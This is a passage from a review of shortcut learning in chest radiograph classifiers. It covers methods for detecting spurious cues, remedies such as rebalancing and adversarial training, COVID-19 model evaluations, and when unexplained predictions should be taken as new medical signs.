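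Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the annotation signal in many places, so other heads make up for the deleted ones. That is possible, but the same result would occur if the network encoded the annotation text and never used it for diagnosis. They measured how painting over the text changed the head's attention and how deleting heads changed the diagnosis, but not whether painting over the text changed the diagnosis, which would help tell the two explanations apart.

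### Asking a language model to flag the cues

All these methods need someone to suspect a cue, or at least a type of cue. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a large language model for part of this step. They trained a linear pneumothorax classifier on top of RAD-DINO, an image encoder they left unchanged. In the 1,152 CheXpert training images, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did.

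A network's raw activations are hard to interpret because each number helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. This autoencoder had a dictionary of 12,288 features and could use only 64 at a time. Fel and colleagues selected the 120 features that best separated images with pneumothorax from those without, then had the language model score each one from 0 to 10 on how likely it was to be a spurious cue rather than evidence of the disease. They gave it no drain labels.

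The model gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. Besides drains, its descriptions included heart-monitor leads near the shoulders, text and side markers along the top border, and a strip of black padding at the bottom. DeGrave and colleagues had found similar markers and borders in heatmaps from their COVID-19 networks.

To see whether these features mattered, the researchers used them to find the directions in which the activations change when a cue is present, then discouraged the classifier from using those directions. For a classifier with output $w\cdot z + b$ and a cue direction $v$, one version adds this penalty to the loss:

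$$\lambda\,(w\cdot v)^2$$

If $w\cdot v$ is zero, moving the activations $z$ along $v$ doesn't change the output. The classifier no longer uses that direction, even though the encoder is unchanged and still encodes the drain.

The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without the penalty and 56.0% when the researchers trained it on data in which drains and disease were unrelated. Several versions of the penalty that used directions based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded 56.0%. A set of eight such directions also almost completely contained the drain direction that the researchers had calculated from drain labels, with an overlap of 0.983 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight random directions would overlap by about 0.1, so the language model had clearly identified the drain.

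The accuracy figures are less certain. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so 56% accuracy means 14 correct classifications, and guessing would get about half of the 25 right. The procedure also partly relied on drain labels. The researchers calculated the directions from 600 images balanced by drain status, and they chose the penalty's settings using a validation set with drain labels.

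The language model's task was also easier than auditing for an unknown cue. A chest drain is visible, and papers have described it as a shortcut since 2019, so the model's training data may well have covered this shortcut. A feature that responded to a scanner's noise might highlight regions that look like ordinary lung, and the model could easily mislabel it as evidence of disease.

### What would establish use

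The most direct evidence that a network uses a cue comes from changing only that cue in the image and seeing whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this for a few radiographs. Adebayo and colleagues did it for whole sets of images, adding the tag and counting how many images changed group. A hospital could test a real classifier by replacing the marker on every test image and, separately, a random patch of the same size, then reporting how many diagnoses changed in each case. This method works only for cues that someone has identified and can edit cleanly. Scanner noise, for example, is difficult to edit without affecting the lungs.

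If editing isn't possible, researchers can train networks on data in which the cue accompanies the diagnosis more or less often, then test them on the same patients. Zech and colleagues did this by engineering pneumonia rates, and Achara and colleagues did it with effusion networks. A difference in the networks' errors points to the cue or to something that usually comes with it. But this tests a way of training networks rather than the particular network a hospital has bought.

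Changing a network's activations can also show that it uses a cue, provided that the predictions change mainly in images with the cue and change more than they would after removing a random component of the same size. If the predictions don't change, that is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the cue. Achara and colleagues removed the direction that encoded sex from their biased networks, and the accuracy stayed the same, even though the networks' errors had already shown that they relied on the patient's sex.

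## Correcting the data and the training, and the disease signal that remains

Most remedies for shortcut learning change the data or the training instead of a finished network. Developers can alter the images, choose different patients, collect more detailed labels or change the training objective.

### Cropping the lungs and erasing text

The simplest remedy is to remove the parts of a radiograph that contain markers and borders. Developers can cover the text, crop the image to a box around the lungs, or black out everything outside the lungs.

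Other cues remain because they affect how the lungs themselves look. Posture and projection change the shape of the lungs and how much of them the heart covers. Exposure and image processing set the grey level of every pixel. Cropping and resizing can make a child's lungs fill the frame like an adult's, but the proportions still differ, and a small crop looks blurrier once enlarged. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) mapped the pixels that reveal whether an image is AP or PA. Laterality markers mattered, but the most important pixels were spread over the whole image, including the lungs.

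Freire and colleagues trained the same three networks on full images and on images with everything outside the lungs blacked out. These are the accuracies on held-out images from the same mixture of sources:

| Network | Full image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 91.3% | 85.3% |
| ResNet50v2 | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| VGG16 | 94.4% | 92.7% |

This small drop is hard to interpret. The networks may have lost some shortcuts, or the team's unreliable masks may have cut away diseased lung.

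Cropping may work better when the data contain no source shortcut. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) describes a network trained on patients from one institution, the University of Chicago, and reports that cropping to the lungs had improved its results.

### Taking both groups from the same hospitals

A more thorough remedy is to collect images of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, scanners and period, so that recognising the source no longer helps a classifier predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues approximated this for pneumonia with a balanced cohort, and the generalisation gap almost disappeared.

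Kuo, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-center validation of an artificial intelligence system for detection of COVID-19*, tested a network on patients with respiratory symptoms. Its AUC was 0.80 when the uninfected patients had a negative RT-PCR test and 0.81 when they were patients who had come to the participating hospitals with similar symptoms before the pandemic, a difference that could be due to chance. Using pre-pandemic patients as negatives therefore seems to do little harm in itself. The bigger problem in the early COVID-19 datasets was probably that their negatives came from different hospitals than their positives.

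If the images already exist, developers can drop some of them to match the groups, or show the rarer combinations to the network more often. Suppose a training set has 475 men with a pleural effusion, 475 women without one, 25 men without one and 25 women with one. A network can get 95% of the images right by recognising the patient's sex. If developers show it each image from the two small groups 19 times as often, sex no longer predicts the diagnosis.

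In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) tried this on CheXpert radiographs with the same 95% link between sex and effusion. Rebalancing raised the networks' AUC from 0.46 to 0.84 on test patients in whom the link was reversed.

Jabbour and colleagues doubt that resampling will work across many institutions, since developers may not know how common the disease is at each one or may have too few images to resample. Resampling is also impossible when confounding is complete, because the data contain no exceptions to repeat.

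### Drawing boxes around the disease

A whole-image label shows that a disease is present but not where. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, tested whether marking the location helps. Radiologists drew boxes around the signs of nine conditions in 34,501 radiographs. The team trained one network, based on the CheXNet design, on whole-image labels and another, CheXDet, on the boxes. CheXDet proposes regions of the image, scores each one for disease, and uses the highest score for the whole image.

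With at least 40% of the training images, the two networks did about equally well on the internal test. They differed more on PadChest, which was absent from training. The middle column shows CheXNet after the team added 179,919 CheXpert images to its training set:

| Condition | CheXNet | CheXNet with more images | CheXDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
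| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The boxes helped most with small signs that can appear in many places. They made no difference for an enlarged heart, which is always in the same place, and the small gain for pneumothorax could be chance. Even with a fifth of the training images, CheXDet had an AUC of 0.74 for fractures. Adding images with ordinary labels mostly didn't help, which fits the idea that more data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut.

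The comparison is imperfect because CheXDet also had a different design and received larger images (768 pixels wide instead of 512). But if those advantages explained the results, CheXDet should have done better on the internal test too. CheXDet's performance also fell on external images, so Luo and colleagues think it still used shortcuts, though less than CheXNet did.

Boxes take effort to draw, and they have other limits. A box around a pneumothorax may also contain the chest drain, and when an infected patient's lungs look clear, the radiograph shows nothing to draw a box around.

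The same study shows that a network can match radiologists on images from its own hospital and be nearly useless elsewhere. On 496 internal test images, CheXNet did as well as three radiologists or better, depending on the threshold. Its AUC for fractures was 0.93 on internal images but 0.51 and 0.55 on the two external datasets, barely better than guessing.

### Penalising a known cue

Developers can also make the network pay for using a cue. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to identify the cue from what the classifier has computed. The classifier has to diagnose the disease while making the adversary fail:

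$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}}$ is the classifier's error on the diagnosis, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}}$ is the adversary's error on the cue, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the adversary's error. The adversary trains at the same time to minimize its own error.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* used this method to remove information about projection from a pneumonia classifier's final score. The score distributions for AP and PA images were visibly different with ordinary training but much closer with adversarial training. After adversarial training, a network given only the score could identify the projection no better than by guessing.

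Making the score independent of projection forces errors if the disease really is more common in one group. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with AP images have pneumonia, and 10 of 100 with PA images. A perfect classifier would flag 30 and 10, but a classifier with an independent score has to flag the same share of both groups. Flagging 20 in each would miss at least 10 patients with pneumonia in the AP group and raise at least 10 false alarms in the PA group. The classifier could still rank patients perfectly within each projection, but not across the two.

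Müller and Berens compared adversarial training with other methods on three tasks: the effusion task, distinguishing handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and detecting deposits called drusen in retinal scans. The shortcut was line thickness in the digit task and an artificial noise filter in the retinal task. In each of the three tasks, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images.

Except for adversarial training, the methods that target the cue divide the network's final features into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the cue, and penalise any dependence between them:

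$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the average error in predicting the disease from $z_1$ and the cue from $z_2$. The methods differ in how they measure the dependence $D$:

- Distance correlation takes every pair of images in a batch and checks whether images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$.
- MINE trains an extra network to estimate how much information the two parts share, by comparing real pairs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ with shuffled ones.
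- MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) penalises differences between the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

The table gives the AUCs on test sets with the link reversed. The last two columns are for the effusion task. They show how accurately a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the disease features, where 50% is guessing, and how long training took:

| Method | Digits | Effusion | Drusen | Sex readable | Minutes |
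|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
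| MINE and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

Müller and Berens rank MINE and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing highest, but prefer the combination because it is much faster. On the digit dataset, training with MINE took 501 minutes, compared with one minute for ordinary training.

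For radiographs, though, rebalancing alone was the simplest method and did almost as well as the best methods. It scored 0.84 and they scored 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 between rounds. After rebalancing, the patient's sex was still fairly easy to predict from the disease features, but the network apparently made little use of it.

Distance correlation did poorly on effusions until Müller and Berens also rebalanced the data. The likely reason is a milder form of the problem with complete confounding. If nearly all the patients with effusions are men, signs of an effusion are also evidence of the patient's sex, so a penalty on information about sex makes the network worse at detecting effusions. Rebalancing removes that conflict, but the conflict can't fully explain the poor results, since MINE worked well without rebalancing.

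The benefits also depend on how strong the shortcut is. On the digits, no method helped substantially unless the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of cases. The networks were also small, with only four final features, two for the disease and two for the cue.

### Borrowing from a cleaner task

Jabbour and colleagues tried to keep a network from learning the shortcut. Their patients all had acute respiratory failure, and the network had to learn to diagnose heart failure from data in which it was perfectly linked to being older than 63. They first trained the network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then on pneumonia in their own patients, where pneumonia wasn't linked to age. Finally, they froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data.

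The AUC for heart failure was 0.84 on patients in whom age and diagnosis were unrelated, compared with 0.66 for a network trained conventionally on the skewed data. The test had only 111 patients, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.73 to 0.92 and 0.54 to 0.77). Still, the method worked even though age and diagnosis matched perfectly in the heart-failure training data. The information that separated them came from the pneumonia task.

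The method stops working if the first task has the same bias. In another experiment, the team used the amount of image smoothing as an artificial shortcut and tested increasingly strong links between it and pneumonia as well. When the link was strong and the smoothing was easy to detect, the advantage over ordinary training nearly disappeared. Freezing the earlier layers also can't remove cues they already encode. Kina and Petersen's classifier, built on an unchanged encoder, still did much worse on pneumothoraces without drains.

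Distillation is another way to use a cleaner dataset. A teacher network trains on curated or balanced images, and a student network then learns from both the teacher and a larger, biased set. Müller and Berens mention a version by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh in which the student learns from the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final outputs. This makes sense if different shortcuts appear at different depths, as the same team's probes suggested. The benchmark did not include distillation, and the student can inherit only what the teacher learned from its data, including any bias the curators missed.

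Palepu and Beam replaced the labels with text. They trained an image network and a text network together, so that each radiograph's features would match those of its own written report better than those of other reports. The hope was that the network would ignore anything the reports don't describe, such as a watermark. They used the stamped radiographs described earlier, then trained the image network briefly on 1% of CheXpert without any symbols. These are the average AUCs over five findings:

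| Network | Symbols on positive images | Symbols on negative images | No symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, then brief clean training | 0.992 | 0.012 | 0.814 |
| Text, before clean training | 0.946 | 0.165 | 0.686 |
| Text, then clean training | 0.897 | 0.648 | 0.804 |

Training on text reduced the reliance on symbols, but most of the improvement came after training on clean images. Before that, the network still usually ranked negative images with a symbol above positive images without one. This is to be expected, because the reports mentioned the findings that the symbols predicted, though never the symbols themselves, so recognising a symbol helped the network match an image to its report. Chest drains may be even harder to correct for, because radiologists often mention them in their reports.

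Training on text also lowered performance on clean data. Among networks that never saw a symbol in training, the one trained on text had an AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.867 for the one trained on labels. In their main text, Palepu and Beam describe the text-trained network as comparable or slightly better, which doesn't match the averages in their appendix.

In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) also favour training on images and text, after comparing it with training on lesion outlines and on relations between images. However, their text is a standard phrase made from each image's label. It can teach the network how medical terms relate to each other, but it adds no detail about an individual image beyond the label.

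### What developers have to know first

Rebalancing and all the methods that penalise a cue require a label for that cue on every training image. These labels are easy to get for sex or projection, which hospitals often record, but impossible to get for a cue nobody has noticed. Cropping requires less, but developers still need to know roughly where the cue is. A network can also switch to another shortcut when developers block the first, as Müller and Berens note, citing the COVID-19 audit.

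Lesion boxes, report text and last-layer training can be used without identifying the shortcut. However, they rely on the boxes, the reports or the first task being free of it, which is difficult to check without knowing what to look for. Collecting both groups at the same hospitals removes many unidentified cues, including scanner noise and marker styles, but not cues that vary between patients in one hospital, such as a drain or a bedside scan.

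### COVID-19 models with no source to recognise

Testing COVID-19 classifiers on infected and uninfected patients from the same institutions gives the best indication of how much disease signal there is. In an early test of this kind, Castiglioni and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.80. The test set had only 110 images, so a rough 95% confidence interval is 0.72 to 0.88.

The Chicago model provides a larger test, with 9,860 patients from one institution. Each had an RT-PCR result and a radiograph taken within two days of the first test. The developers trained a CheXNet-type network on NIH radiographs, then on RSNA pneumonia images, and finally on their own patients' radiographs. The AUC was 0.76 on the 1,972 patients they held out.

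*Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* then tested the network on another 5,893 patients from the same institution, many of them imaged later in the pandemic. The AUC fell to 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.70). The drop does not seem to be due to new virus variants or vaccination, because the AUC was still 0.66 for patients imaged in the same period as the original ones and 0.67 for unvaccinated patients. Automated scores of disease severity on the radiographs also did not differ significantly between the two test sets.

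The paper suggests overfitting as an explanation, but the original 1,972 patients were also absent from training, so overfitting to individual training images should have lowered the network's score on them too. The two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the team didn't measure. A network can therefore lose about a third of its advantage over guessing even on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data.

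Recognising the type of X-ray machine can't explain the network's remaining AUC of 0.67. About 11% of patients imaged on portable machines were infected, compared with 15% of those imaged on fixed ones, so a rule based only on the machine would have an AUC of about 0.54. The network's AUC was 0.68 on images from portable machines and 0.69 on those from fixed ones.

Kuo and colleagues tested their network on 5,894 patients with respiratory symptoms in the United States, Italy and Hong Kong, and found an AUC of 0.79. That figure is harder to interpret because nearly half the infected patients came from a New York collection with no uninfected patients, and three of the Italian sites had also supplied images of other patients for training. The AUC was 0.78 at the two Hong Kong hospitals, which had both infected and uninfected patients and supplied no images for the network's final round of training.

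These are the results for tests in which both groups came from the same institutions, including those of Pedrosa and colleagues' retrained networks:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Castiglioni and colleagues, held-out patients | 0.80 |
| Chicago, original test | 0.76 |
| Chicago, new patients | 0.67 |
| Kuo and colleagues, Hong Kong | 0.78 |
| Pedrosa and colleagues, Granada | 0.830 |
| Pedrosa and colleagues, Vila Nova de Gaia | 0.725 |

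These results are all far below the 0.99 of the early papers, but clearly better than guessing. Some of this performance may come from cues other than the disease. In Kuo and colleagues' test, for example, infected patients were on average seven years younger than the others. Based on the published age groups, ranking younger patients as more likely to be infected would give an AUC of about 0.61. But the network scored 0.78 among patients under 65 and 0.80 among older ones, so a broad difference in age explains little of the result.

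The network had also not simply learned to recognise very ill people. Only 33% of the infected patients had severe symptoms, compared with 57% of the uninfected ones, so a network that treated severe illness as a sign of COVID-19 would have tended to score the uninfected patients higher. The AUC rose from 0.72 for patients with mild symptoms to 0.90 for those with severe symptoms, as one would expect if the network used visible lung disease.

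Radiographs contain a moderate signal of COVID-19, and networks can learn at least part of it when recognising the source of an image doesn't help. It is therefore too strong to claim that such models learn nothing about the disease. The early classifiers may still not have learned this signal, since recognising the source was easier in the data they trained on.

### How radiologists did on the same images

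Kuo and colleagues also compared their network with radiologists on 852 radiographs from Granada, half of them from infected patients. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, judged whether each image showed signs of COVID-19 pneumonia, and the majority decided:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 82.9% | 56.8% |
| Radiologists | 51.6% | 99.1% |

The network found more of the infected patients than the radiologists did, but it wrongly flagged 184 of the 426 uninfected patients, while the radiologists wrongly flagged four. Much of this difference arose because the developers had set the network's threshold to catch about 90% of infected patients in earlier tests, whereas the radiologists reported only signs they could see. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 75% for the radiologists and 70% for the network. The network's AUC was 0.82,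 but the radiologists have no directly comparable figure because they gave only yes-or-no answers.

The counts show that the network picked up something the radiologists had not reported. It flagged 353 infected patients and they flagged 220, so it must have flagged at least 133 (65%) of the 206 they missed. It flagged at most 44% of the uninfected patients whom the radiologists cleared. The network may have detected faint opacities that the radiologists saw but didn't consider convincing, or it may have used age, posture or some other patient characteristic.

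## When an unexplained prediction is taken for a new medical sign

In Granada, the network tested by Kuo and colleagues flagged at least 133 infected patients even though three experienced radiologists had cleared their radiographs by majority vote. A reader could easily conclude that these radiographs contain a sign of COVID-19 that medicine has overlooked, and several papers from the pandemic encouraged that conclusion.

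### What the papers claimed

Kuo and colleagues write that recent studies had shown neural networks learning "COVID-19 features on CXR [chest X-ray] that may be nonobvious to radiologists". They cite five papers, including *COVID-Net*, whose evidence was a few heatmaps over the lungs and a high score on a benchmark in which almost every negative image came from one collection. Another describes DeepCOVID-XR, which its developers trained and tested on a large American clinical dataset. This is better evidence, but a good score on hospital patients shows only that their radiographs contain some signal. To show that radiologists can't see the signal, researchers would have to test the network on patients whose radiographs look clear to radiologists.

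Kuo and colleagues present one such patient, a 49-year-old man with two or three days of mild symptoms and a normal-looking radiograph. Their network correctly classified him as positive, but it also wrongly classified about 40% of the uninfected patients in the same test as positive, so a single correct result could easily be luck.

Pedrosa and colleagues write that "super-human performance in detection of COVID-19 has been reported in multiple studies", and go on to dispute those claims. The early papers commonly reported figures above 95%, and radiologists do much worse. Pedrosa and colleagues cite a study by Stephanie and colleagues in which four radiologists read 508 radiographs. Up to two days after diagnosis, the radiologists' sensitivity was 55% and their specificity was 83%. After more than 11 days, sensitivity was 79% and specificity was 70%. The networks were tested on different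 images, so these figures don't show whether networks or radiologists would do better on the same patients.

Pedrosa and colleagues then compared networks and radiologists on the same images. The networks were clearly better on the merged public set and the Valencian data, but only when their training had included images from the dataset being tested. In these two datasets, infected and uninfected patients came mostly or entirely from separate collections. In the Granada and Vila Nova de Gaia datasets, infected and uninfected patients in each came from a single hospital. There the difference between the radiologists and the locally retrained network was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which lowered the threshold to 0.0024. The p-value was 0.014 for Granada. For Vila Nova de Gaia, the paper gives 0.037 in its text and 0.37 in its table, both above the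 threshold.

The superhuman margin therefore appeared where recognising the source would help, and was much less certain where it wouldn't.

### From accuracy to discovery

When a network is accurate and no known sign explains its accuracy, it may have found a new sign, or it may be using an unidentified trace of the scanner, the ward or the image processing. Arguments for a new sign usually rest on this unexplained accuracy, which doesn't establish one because such a trace would produce it too.

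Bayes' rule makes the gap clear. Let $E$ be the observation that a network scores highly and nobody can say why:

$$\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid E)}{P(\text{artefact}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{sign})}{P(E\mid \text{artefact})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign})}{P(\text{artefact})}$$

The last fraction is the odds of a new sign over an artefact before anyone trained the network. The fraction before it compares how well a new sign and an artefact predict $E$. If both predict it equally well, that fraction is 1 and the result leaves the odds unchanged. The starting odds of a new sign were also poor for most COVID-19 datasets of 2020, because a cue that separated the two collections was certain to exist, while a new sign was only a conjecture.

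A very high score can even count against a new sign. Suppose that in a share $u$ of infected patients the virus has left no trace on the radiograph. A network that uses only the disease can't rank these patients above uninfected ones except by luck, so it wins half of those pairs. Even if it wins all the others,

$$\text{AUC} \le (1-u) + \tfrac{1}{2}u = 1 - \tfrac{u}{2}$$

The radiologists who worked with Pedrosa and colleagues reread 41 infected images from Valencia and judged about a quarter of them to be neither indicative of COVID-19 nor undetermined. If those images contain no trace of the disease, the highest possible AUC is about 0.88. Yet the network retrained on the Valencian data averaged 0.984, which would require that no more than 3% of infected images lack any trace. Either nearly all the clear-looking images contain a sign that the radiologists missed, or the network identified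 which collection the images came from. Forty-one images give only a rough estimate, but the second explanation does not require an undiscovered sign. Ben Ahmed and colleagues reasoned similarly when an AUC of 0.997 made them suspicious of their own network.

Still, accuracy beyond that of experts does not prove an error. Achara and colleagues note that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features needed to do so reliably. Male and female bodies do differ, so the networks may well be using real anatomy that people haven't learned to see. Difficulty in naming a feature doesn't help to decide whether it is a real sign, because artefacts can be just as hard to describe. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a radiograph came from, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions in an NIH image indicated the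 source, and much of that signal had no obvious name.

### Rejecting a sign because it is unfamiliar

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because doctors don't already use it. Jabbour and colleagues describe the clinically relevant signs of a disease as "those that a clinician would use to make a diagnosis". That definition was harmless in their experiments because they had planted the misleading link themselves. As a general rule, it would make it impossible to discover new signs, because clinicians can't use a sign that nobody has found yet.

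In their COVID-19 audit, DeGrave and colleagues treated the diaphragm and the outline of the heart as likely confounders, partly because radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 there, though their edits to the shoulder region of the images also pointed to posture as a confounder. In 2020 radiologists had had only months to learn what COVID-19 looks like, so their habits were weaker evidence than they would be for ordinary pneumonia.

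People who are short of breath often can't inhale fully, so the diaphragm sits higher in the image. A high diaphragm could therefore be an effect of illness, though not one specific to COVID-19, or it could mean that the patient was slumped in bed. Neither a heatmap nor a list of the places radiologists usually check can show which explanation is right.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues expected a network that used real disease features to rely mainly on pixels inside the lungs. This is reasonable for pneumonia, but a disease that also affects the heart could leave signs outside the lungs. The heatmaps they made after retraining the network on data from extra sources were inconclusive.

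Researchers can also dismiss a correct prediction because the label is wrong. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports more false positives among images labelled negative that were taken close to the time of diagnosis. Lung changes can persist long after an infection, and the RT-PCR test misses some infected patients, so some of these apparent errors may have been detections of real disease. A network that had found a new medical sign would also produce apparent errors of this kind.

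### Knee radiographs, beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose predictions that nobody would take for a medical discovery. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 knee radiographs from the Osteoarthritis Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health. They trained networks to predict from these whether a patient drank beer or ate refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives a standard 18-layer network's AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

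These scores are well above chance, but Hill and colleagues write that the networks are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer hidden within our knees". Dartmouth Health, where they work, points to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers of the clinical site. If people in one city eat more refried beans than people in another, a network that recognises the site can predict diet. Dartmouth Health also reports that the networks could learn the year of an X-ray, and that attempts to remove such cues had little success because the networks learned others.

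The score for beer matches the 0.725 that Pedrosa and colleagues' retrained network achieved for COVID-19 in Vila Nova de Gaia, so such a score alone isn't a reason to believe that a network has found a medical sign. The match doesn't make the COVID-19 result spurious, since COVID-19 is known to affect the lungs, while beer isn't known to leave a mark on the knee.

Equipment may not fully explain the prediction. Men have larger knees than women on average, and they tend to drink more beer. If, to use invented figures, 70% of beer drinkers and 45% of abstainers were men, a model that only recognised men would predict beer drinking with an AUC of 0.63, the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The model would be using real anatomy, and the cue would work on any scanner, but it would not be a sign of beer drinking. Showing that a model uses an anatomical feature is therefore not enough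 to show that the feature is a sign of disease.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* says the knee predictions should have been impossible if the model had any real understanding. That seems mistaken, because a program that understood knees perfectly could still infer sex and build from them, then use those to guess at habits. The paper is more convincing when it repeats Hill and colleagues' call for "extraordinary scrutiny" of what such models produce. It also notes that the heatmaps for these predictions were spurious.

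The claim was too absurd for readers to mistake it for a discovery. If a model had used the same images to predict who would respond to a new arthritis drug, also with an AUC of 0.73, readers might have mistaken the same cues for a finding about the joint.

### Recorded race and the search for a feature

Another case is harder because the prediction was far more accurate and held up in many kinds of image. In a preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, reported that networks could identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images. The journal version is Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The team trained and tested networks on several collections, including radiographs of the chest, hand and neck. AuntMinnie's *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI* lists the AUCs:

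| Type of image | AUC for self-reported race |
|---|---|
| Radiographs | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Chest CT | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

Clinical experts often couldn't identify race from the images. According to TechTarget, the team tested whether body mass index, tissue density, breast density, bone density, age, sex and disease labels explained the networks' predictions, and none did, alone or in combination. The team also applied low-pass filters, which keep only broad changes in brightness, and high-pass filters, which keep only fine detail. The networks still recognised race in some images so altered that the researchers could no longer tell what they showed.

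The team had ruled out only the explanations it tested, so its results don't show that radiographs contain some unknown bodily mark of race. TechTarget took the success in predicting race across image types and datasets to mean that the type of image and its environment were not significant factors. That doesn't follow if hospitals tend to image different groups in different ways, because a difference in practice shared by many hospitals will appear in many datasets, as the use of bedside imaging for severely ill patients does.

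Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) later showed, in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, that a classifier could identify race from only the number of pixels of each shade of grey in a radiograph. Scrambling the pixels would destroy the lungs, ribs and heart but leave these counts unchanged, so the classifier didn't need the shape of any organ. The result has two possible explanations, because the greys depend both on the amount of tissue in the chest and on exposure and image processing.

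Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that part of the signal AI models use to recognize race comes from how staff take and process the images. Limiting the effect of these factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a classifier to miss disease more often in some patient groups than in others. The rest of the signal could come from anatomy, other differences in care, or both.

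Lotter's paper appeared three years after the preprint and partly explained the predictions by imaging settings. A researcher who had announced a new anatomical marker in 2021 because nobody could explain the predictions would have been relying on a gap in knowledge. The race labels add a further difficulty because they record how people describe themselves, so no laboratory test could confirm that a feature in the lungs "is" race. A feature of COVID-19 should have some connection to the infection that researchers can check.

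### What would distinguish a sign from an artefact

Four kinds of observation bear on whether an unexplained feature in the lungs is a real sign of COVID-19:

| Observation | Expected from a real sign in the lungs | Expected from a trace of how staff made the image |
|---|---|---|
| Infected and uninfected patients come from one scanner and one ward | The score still separates them | The score no longer separates them |
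| The lungs are hidden | The score stops working | The score may keep working |
| Only the suspected feature changes | The prediction changes | The prediction changes |
| Later scans, tissue or laboratory findings become available | High scores go with more disease than in similar patients with low scores | High scores add nothing once scanner, ward and patient characteristics match |

The Granada data come close to a comparison of people with and without COVID-19 who were imaged on one scanner and came from one ward. Pedrosa and colleagues state that all the images were PA views from the same equipment, so neither the scanner nor the projection can explain a network's success there. Kuo and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.82 on these images, and the one that Pedrosa and colleagues retrained had an AUC of 0.830. The selection criteria are otherwise unknown, so the people with and without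 COVID-19 may have come from different wards.

A network could classify the Granada images well without finding a new medical sign. The radiologists who worked with Pedrosa and colleagues classed 82% of the uninfected patients there as normal, so detecting any abnormality would help a great deal in identifying infected patients. They called only 26% of the infected images indicative of COVID-19, or 54% counting those they marked as undetermined. In more than a quarter of infected patients, then, they noticed something but would not attribute it to COVID-19. Radiologists who must answer yes or no, as in Kuo and colleagues' study, may clear many such patients, whereas a network with a lower threshold would flag them.

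The lower bound on the network's extra detections is also modest. Among the patients whom the radiologists cleared, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, roughly what age alone achieved in Kuo and colleagues' international test. The Granada patients may have had a different mix of ages, and the true figure could be higher than the bound, but a cue of that strength would be enough to produce the lower bound.

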